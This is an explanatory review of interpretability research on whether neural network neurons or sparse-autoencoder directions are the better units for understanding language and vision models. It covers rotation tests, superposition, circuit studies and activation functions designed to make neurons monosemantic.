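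A match can be far from perfect and still be better than the match for random directions. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) tested whether networks converge on the same axes or only on the same space, with arbitrary axes. The test gradually rotated the activations of ResNet-20 networks, which are also image classifiers, and found evidence that the axes were not arbitrary. The paper's measure also works for layers of different sizes, because a neuron can divide its match between several others. If one layer has two neurons and the other has three, each neuron has a weight of 1/2 in the first layer and 1/3 in the second, and the measure divides these weights to give the highest total correlation.

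### Vision, hearing and the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended this approach to several kinds of brain recording and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They found consistent axes in three comparisons:

- between individual brains
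- between networks with different architectures and training objectives
- between brains and networks that process the same kind of input

The networks develop axes similar to the brain's selective responses to faces or food, even though they have no interest in these things. The importance of faces and food to humans may therefore not be needed to explain the brain's responses. Khosla and colleagues also found that the original axes needed fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and that they improved generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. Matching single axes also distinguished between models of the brain that standard measures rated about equally.

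Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small image classifiers with an extra term in the loss that either raised or lowered the match between one layer and the same layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate than those trained to differ from it, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. They attribute this to nonlinearities such as ReLU, which make some axes better than others.

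But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the axes, because the matching score also depends on the distances between activations. A network trained to lower that score may have ended up with a worse arrangement of inputs as well as different axes. A cleaner comparison would hold the distances fixed. Robinson (2025) points to a different cause, finding that whether specialised neurons like those in the brain emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on architecture.

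### Twelve language models

Language models are a harder case, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to about 3 billion parameters. Three of the models were versions of Mamba, which is not a transformer. The researchers averaged each model's activations over the tokens of a sentence, or of a single word when the target was a set of word ratings.

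They then used one part of the data to match each dimension of the target to the coordinate of the stream that correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. They measured each pair's correlation on held-out data, since some of the hundreds of coordinates will correlate with any target by chance and would make the scores too high. They repeated the procedure for ten random rotations.

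**Other models.** De Varda and colleagues first compared Pythia-160M with the residual streams of the 11 other models and of a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start, all reading the same 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a difference of 0.021. The original axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs, so the effect does not depend on a shared architecture.

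The second target was brain activity, recorded with fMRI in two experiments while people read these sentences. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, so this comparison does not involve single brain cells. De Varda and colleagues used the most reliable voxels in the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The score fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it fell for all 12 models in both.

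These scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. A selected voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 on average in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. But most people saw each sentence in three sessions, and the researchers averaged the responses. By a standard formula, a perfect prediction of that average could reach a correlation of around 0.5. Noise alone cannot explain scores below 0.1, so a single coordinate captures only a small part of what a voxel does.

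**Linguistic features.** The third kind of target was properties that people can name. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a made-up word has a correct ending or whether a sentence is grammatical. The category test contrasted phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". The rest were people's ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves each of the senses, or of the word's emotional tone.

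| Target | Original score minus random score | Models in which the original axes did better | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar of sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the rotation whose axes best matched the target, then tested those axes on held-out data. The resulting rotation beat the original axes for every model on every target, by a large margin for other models and linguistic features and a smaller one for the brain. The researchers therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", since they are better than random axes but far from the best available.

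For a single yes-or-no feature, finding the best rotation is equivalent to fitting a linear probe. A rotation can align any direction with a coordinate, so the highest possible score is that of the best weighted sum of all the coordinates. The last column of the table therefore shows that the models represent these features well along some direction, but this direction is usually not close to a coordinate of the stream.

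De Varda and colleagues also looked for one rotation that would suit all 16 linguistic tasks. Its scores were within 0.015 of those for separate rotations. This is less surprising given that the tasks have only 23 target dimensions in total, while each model's stream has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The result does not show that a rotation could give every feature in the model its own coordinate.

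### Sparser readouts and growth during training

A linear readout can recover a feature in any set of axes, but the number of coordinates it relies on can depend on the axes. De Varda and colleagues fitted readouts for the linguistic features and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. In every model, the readouts were sparser in the original axes than after random rotation. They suggest that this sparsity could reduce interference between features, but did not test it.

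They also followed the effect through training, using pairs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models in each pair differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Before training, the average gap between original and random axes was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and it had grown at every model size. Most of the growth came after the first 60 billion tokens, and the gap kept growing until the last checkpoint. Training therefore produces most of the effect, perhaps through the Adam optimizer. Contravariance theory, by contrast, predicts no special axes in the residual stream.

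The same models show that the two kinds of measure can change differently during training. In all but the smallest, the match between single coordinates peaked early, after 500 to 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell and partly recovered. In the two largest, the RSA score rose throughout training. Distances alone would therefore have shown two models growing steadily more alike, but not the fall in the match or the slow growth of the gap.

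### What a small but consistent gap shows

The agreement among all 12 models is strong evidence that the gap exists, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. If original and random axes were equally good, each model would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all 12 would agree about once in 2,000 times. De Varda and colleagues report this probability, which would be the same if the gap were ten times larger. The models are also not fully independent, since four are sizes of GPT-2 and three are sizes of Mamba. In terms of size, a correlation of 0.27 means that a coordinate accounts for about 7% of the variation in its match, compared with about 6% for a correlation of 0.25.

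An average can also hide large differences between coordinates. The gap of 0.021 between models could arise if every target coordinate had a slightly better match in the original axes, or if one in 20 had a match that was better by 0.42 and the rest gained nothing. In the first case, inspecting a coordinate would be hardly more useful than inspecting a random direction. In the second, a few coordinates would be well worth inspecting, but a researcher would need to know which ones.

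Outlier coordinates in the residual stream could explain part of the gap. Suppose two coordinates each match a different target perfectly, but the first varies 20 times as much as the second. After a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate dominates both new axes, so they match the first target almost perfectly but have a correlation of only 0.05 with the second. The average score falls from 1 to 0.52, whereas it would fall only to 0.71 if both coordinates varied equally. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and any punctuation or special token at the end, because their activations were far larger and inflated the results. Ordinary tokens can have outlier coordinates too, so some of the remaining gap may reflect how large the coordinates are rather than what they respond to.

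A large gap between neurons and random directions would not show that the neurons are monosemantic. Suppose a layer represents 100 uncorrelated, equally variable features, and one neuron has a correlation of 0.4 with "plural" and 0.4 with "past tense". A random direction would typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with each feature, so the neuron is four times as strongly related to "plural" as a typical random direction is. Under the rotation test, this would be evidence that the axes are special. But the neuron is polysemantic, because someone who saw it active could not tell which of the two features was present.

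The gap between the original axes and the best rotation is much smaller in vision and hearing networks and in the brain's sensory areas than in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this is because the same activations in a language model must carry grammar, word meaning and reasoning. The difference could also come from architecture, since convolutional networks usually apply an elementwise nonlinearity to each layer's values. Running the same test on MLP neurons would help to separate the two explanations.

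### How superposition hides agreement

Two networks may also match poorly because they combine the same features differently in their neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the score. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs, a neuron for features 1 and 2 in one network and a neuron for features 2 and 3 in the other share one feature and have a correlation of 0.5.

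Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair combined their shared features differently, and almost no neuron in one had a close counterpart in the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the recovered feature strengths instead of comparing neurons. Agreement rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron pairs had stored fewer of the same features.

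The results for full-sized image classifiers were more mixed. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the agreement between two vision transformers in both layers the researchers tested. For two ResNet-50 networks, it raised agreement in a late layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. Features in the intermediate layer may already be fairly separate, so the sparse autoencoder's errors may outweigh its benefits there. These features also improved linear predictions of activity in the human visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse autoencoders might have constructed new features rather than recovered the networks' own.

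Measures based on distances have a similar problem. They ignore rotations, but Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that they do depend on how features share dimensions. Let G = WᵀW be the table of dot products between one network's feature directions, and let G′ be the same table for the other network. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the RSA score is approximately

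Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ G′ᵢⱼ²)

and linear CKA gives the same result. Suppose that two networks each store the same three features in two neurons. One gives features 1 and 2 opposite directions and puts feature 3 at right angles to them. The other gives features 1 and 3 opposite directions and puts feature 2 at right angles. The sum on top is 3 and each sum below is 5, so the score is 0.6, although both networks represent exactly the same features.

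The effect grows with compression. If two networks store the same n features in m neurons along unrelated random directions, and m is much smaller than n, the score is about m/n. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it is about 0.1. So two networks can score low even when they represent the same features. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair was more compressed.

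Liu and colleagues also compared pretrained vision models, and in most cases one model's sparse autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the team trained the two models' sparse autoencoders together, with a loss that already rewarded features of one model for reconstructing the other's activations. The features also had twice as many dimensions as the activations.

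Different packing could also shrink the gap in the rotation test, because it lowers the score in the original axes towards the score in random ones. The features of different language models might therefore agree more closely than the modest gap suggests. However, Longon and colleagues point out that networks with shared axes may have converged on similar packings. Their neurons would then match each other well but still mix the same unrelated features.

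## Are neurons or learned directions the better units for studying language models?

Researchers who doubt that single neurons are readable usually train a second network to search for meaningful directions. Much of the work on language models after 2023 took this approach. In 2026, several groups argued that the second network is often unnecessary, because the neurons of current models are easier to read than earlier studies suggested.

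### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. Researchers run a finished language model on a lot of text and collect the activation vectors h from one layer. For each h, the SAE computes a strength for every direction in its set,

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

and then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

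ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the biases bᵢ and c, and the directions dᵢ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises every active direction, so most strengths end up at zero. It includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate. Training doesn't specify what the directions should mean, so researchers interpret them afterwards from the inputs that activate them. Papers usually call these directions "features", but the term "learned direction" distinguishes the direction from the property it may represent.

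Suppose an SAE learns the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71) for a layer of two neurons, and uses the same vectors as encoder weights, with no biases. If only the third feature is active, at strength 2, then h is (−1.41, −1.41). The encoder returns (0, 0, 2), and the SAE rebuilds h exactly. But if the first feature is active at 3 and the third at 1.41, then h is (2, −1). The encoder returns (2, 0, 0), so the SAE rebuilds h as (2, 0) and misses the third feature.

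A search through possible combinations of features could recover them better than the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose the weaker encoder partly because a search might recover features that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE resembles an MLP layer, so it should recover features from superposition about as well as an MLP layer can.

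### Early evidence for directions

An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success does not show whether one neuron or thousands carry a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does almost as well as a larger one, a single neuron carries most of what a linear readout can recover, but if accuracy keeps rising with k, the feature is spread across multiple neurons. In the language models they studied, early layers represented many features with sparse combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature. A probe cannot confirm that a neuron is dedicated to one feature, because the neuron may also respond to something the researchers did not test.

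Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and learned directions more directly. They studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion MLP activation vectors, and studied a set of 4,096 directions in detail. An annotator rated how interpretable neurons and directions were on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for samples from the learned directions and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator had no hypothesis about what activated the neuron.

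The neurons and learned directions came from the same layer, which makes this comparison cleaner than many later ones. But the model was tiny, with a single layer of ReLU neurons, and nobody knew whether the result would hold for a commercial model.

### One hundred directions against one hundred neurons

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million directions, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token.

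Some of the directions were very specific. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set its strength to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another direction responded to errors in computer code, including a misspelt variable and a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its strength made the model output an error message for correct code. Lowering it on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the error.

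These directions could still have been copies of neurons, because every earlier MLP block writes to the residual stream. To check, the researchers compared a random sample of directions from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of them, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

They then compared 100 random directions with 100 random MLP neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of what activated each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The accuracy of these predictions measured how interpretable the unit was. In a second test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well a unit's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This test used neurons from the layer just before the part of the stream that the SAE took as input. The learned directions scored significantly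 higher on average in both tests.

This is good evidence that a random learned direction was easier to describe than a random neuron in that model, but weaker evidence about what neurons do, because both tests score a unit by the inputs that activate it. They would therefore undervalue a neuron like the one that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts. They also don't measure coverage, whether a direction is active every time its supposed feature is present, which Templeton and colleagues found difficult to quantify. The directions they examined closely also became less specific when only weakly active, which is a common criticism of neurons.

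### A circuit of about 200 neurons

The case for neurons relies on a different kind of test. A circuit is a set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units such a circuit needs. They point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs often treated the coordinates of MLP outputs as neurons, which they are not. They instead used MLP activations, which have a privileged basis.

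Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder examples include a second noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where "does" is correct despite the plural "managers". For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to select a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

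To test a circuit, the researchers leave its neurons alone and set every other neuron to its average over the dataset. They also do the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons. If m₀ is the result when every neuron is at its average, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with everything but the circuit working − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

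A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 when every neuron is at its average. If m is 4.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If m is 1.2 with only the rest of the model, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A faithful circuit whose completeness is well above 0 would leave out a backup mechanism elsewhere in the model.

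Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the neurons were chosen with integrated gradients, the usual method. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's importance from gradients at several points between the two sentences of a pair, which is slow and can be noisy. A newer method, RelP, needs only one pass. It treats some parts of the calculation, such as the attention pattern and the divisor in RMSNorm, as constants so that the rest becomes linear. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAEs closed. RelP was used only to choose the neurons, and all the tests ran on the original model.

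Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny share. But those 200 account only for the choice between singular and plural, not for everything required to produce a verb. The researchers tested neurons by replacing their activations with their averages. This doesn't change a neuron whose activation is the same for every sentence in the dataset, so the circuit can leave that neuron out. The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections instead, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

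#### From Dallas to Austin

The second task required two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Researchers had earlier traced these steps in another model with cross-layer transcoders, which learn directions that account for the computation of MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

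Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories from the earlier study. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, usually as expected from the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

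Changing the activation of one neuron alone in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is strong causal evidence that a single neuron can matter for a recognisable step. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand from the 257 and had already excluded 12 others. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

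### The argument that networks are "already clean"

Arora and colleagues did not claim that most neurons have one meaning. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, comes much closer to that claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that networks do not pack unrelated features together for lack of space, and that most apparent mixtures arise when one function grows into related ones.

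InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata reports that retraining the model with ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things most.

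Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. *Zoom In* explained this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and definitions all changed in between. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends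 on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

The essay drew both praise and criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The article also reports that Cammarata now attributes the responses of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share. This explanation must still account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

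#### Do weak activations matter?

Weak activations are central to the dispute. Some neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks looked monosemantic when strongly active, even though the network used superposition. An audit that focuses on strong activations would therefore find one main feature for each of these neurons, just as it would in a network without superposition.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only some groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though a vague description might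 be enough to pass this test. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models. Each model could drop neurons until its loss rose by 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary "dense" models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

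| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested looks less sparse if we include its shared expert, which processes every token. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%.

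These numbers are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues held the neurons outside the circuit at their averages and had to preserve only the model's choice between two verb forms. The pruning tests set the removed neurons to zero and had to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text. A model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a token even if only a few hundred determine whether the next verb is singular.

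#### Two meanings, but seldom at once

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

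The 1% figure is useful for explaining a particular output, because the context usually determines which of a neuron's meanings applies. But it is not evidence against superposition, which works best when the features that share a neuron are rarely active together.

### Faults of learned directions

An SAE only approximates the layer it describes. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, tried to express this kind of error as a loss of computing power used in training. When researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model typically predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. In the replies, Leo Gao largely agreed but also wanted to judge SAEs by how well people can explain their directions.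 Neel Nanda replied that converting the error to computing power is difficult and that an SAE could be useful even if it reconstructs activations badly.

Neurons have no reconstruction error if researchers keep them all. If they discard the weak activations, Bushnaq's warning applies to neurons too, because a small percentage rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training. The 2.9% from the pruning test may therefore be more serious than it sounds.

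#### Splitting and absorption

A learned direction may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so the list of directions depends partly on the SAE size the researcher picks. Similarly, Cammarata's car neurons became more specific as the networks grew. But a trained model's neurons are fixed, whereas two researchers can get different lists of directions from the same model by training SAEs of different sizes.

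Absorption occurs when the direction for a specific feature also encodes a more general one, so the general direction stays inactive where it should be active. Suppose that "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so an activation for a dog is (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct this vector with both directions at a total strength of 2, or with the single direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. The sparsity penalty, which is supposed to separate features, is smaller for the single direction. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by leaving "animal" inactive on dogs, and someone who monitored "animal" would miss them.

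Training SAEs on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on the full amount.

#### Different runs, different directions

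Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the directions were reproducible by pairing those of each smaller run with those of the 500-million-vector run and counting strict matches. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% matched at 5 million vectors and 29% at 50 million, even though the reconstructions were already close to those of the full run. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same directions.

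Earlier work by Paulo and Belrose also showed that SAEs trained on the same data with different random starting weights learned substantially different directions. Ghosh and colleagues describe two replies. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the directions stay similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in low-dimensional spaces that recur across seeds. On this account, SAEs may reliably find the same plane but learn different axes within it, much as the choice of axes is arbitrary in a layer without a privileged basis.

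These replies support claims about groups of directions, but not the claim that one particular direction is a natural unit of the model. Neurons avoid this problem only within a single trained model. Brown and colleagues found with image classifiers that training the network itself from a different starting point also changes its neurons.

### Do the two sides conflict?

Much of the evidence is compatible, because having small circuits, having units with single meanings and having units with readable labels are different properties. Suppose that a model with 459,000 neurons had 10,000 skills, and that each skill used a circuit of 200 neurons. The average neuron would then belong to more than four circuits (10,000 × 200 / 459,000 ≈ 4.4), so most neurons could serve several skills even though every circuit was small.

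A circuit can also be more selective than any of its neurons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, which a ReLU unit learns by being active on the right ones. Suppose words have lengths of 1, 2 or 3. A ReLU unit that reads only the length is active on one side of a cut-off, so it can't be active only at length 2. But if one unit is active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, length 2 is the only one that activates both. Zhang and colleagues add that a neuron's activating inputs always form a set, so whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on whether people have a word for that set.

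The main studies also looked at different places in the model:

| Study | Neurons | Learned directions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP activations | The same MLP activations | Human ratings |
| Templeton and colleagues | MLP neurons, including the layer before the SAE | Middle of the residual stream | Automated descriptions and ratings |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP activations | MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream | Circuit size |

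Arora and colleagues showed that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built from SAE directions. They did not show that random neurons are as easy to describe as random SAE directions, and Templeton and colleagues found the directions easier to describe, though they did not show that circuits need them. Bricken and colleagues compared both kinds of unit in the same layer, but only in a very small model. A fairer test would use a large current model and apply the same scoring method to its MLP neurons and to directions learned from those neurons' activations. It would also examine the weak activations of both kinds of unit and their effects on the output.

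Researchers disagree about why neurons have several meanings. If Cammarata is right, a neuron's meanings are mostly related, and following its training can show how. But if features share neurons merely because they rarely occur together, there may be no such explanation for a neuron's meanings. The pruning and circuit results do not settle the question, because both explanations allow a neuron to have one dominant function.

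In practice, the better unit depends on the part of the model being studied. The residual stream has no neurons, and its coordinates are only slightly better than random directions, so learned directions have a clear role there. In an MLP, neurons represent the activations exactly and need no extra training, so they are a sensible starting point. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also expects that no single tool will be enough. He describes MLPs as fairly sparse and already tractable, but expects the residual stream and attention to need other methods.

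Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. A trained classifier is therefore probably better for detection when good labels are available, while neurons are more attractive when there are no labels.

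Results on ordinary text may not carry over to the cases that matter most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers originally hoped to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron well on common text could miss a second function that appears only on unusual prompts. SAEs have the same weakness, because a feature that hardly ever occurs in the training text contributes almost nothing to their loss.

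## Can a network be trained so that its neurons match features?

If a network's neurons are hard to read, researchers can change the network instead of searching for better units inside it. Each attempt also tests what keeps features from aligning with single neurons. For example, when Abedsoltan and colleagues replaced ReLU with a gated activation, more of the active neurons specialised. Other researchers have aimed for alignment deliberately, but their networks have usually made worse predictions or needed more neurons or computing power.

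### An activation function that makes neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting by far the largest shares. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A strong feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while an equally strong feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength.

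With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU fixed the performance loss. Models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure the gain, members of the team inspected 60 SoLU neurons and 60 ordinary neurons at each of five model sizes, without knowing which were which. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. With 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with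 the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the LayerNorm may account for part of the gain.

The LayerNorm's rescaling can also enlarge the spread-out features that SoLU has just shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the model was using small activations to keep features in superposition. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but performance also fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm could restore them, which supports the suspicion. Someone who inspected only the values before the LayerNorm might miss these features.

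The team later lost confidence in its measure too, because an architecture can make strong activations clean without doing the same for weak ones.

### Equal loss with very different neurons

A sufficiently wide layer can have monosemantic neurons without performing worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 sparse features, of which eight were active at once on average, into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recover the features. They then activated one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

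Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many more neurons were polysemantic. Whether features and neurons matched therefore depended on the path that training took rather than on the loss it reached.

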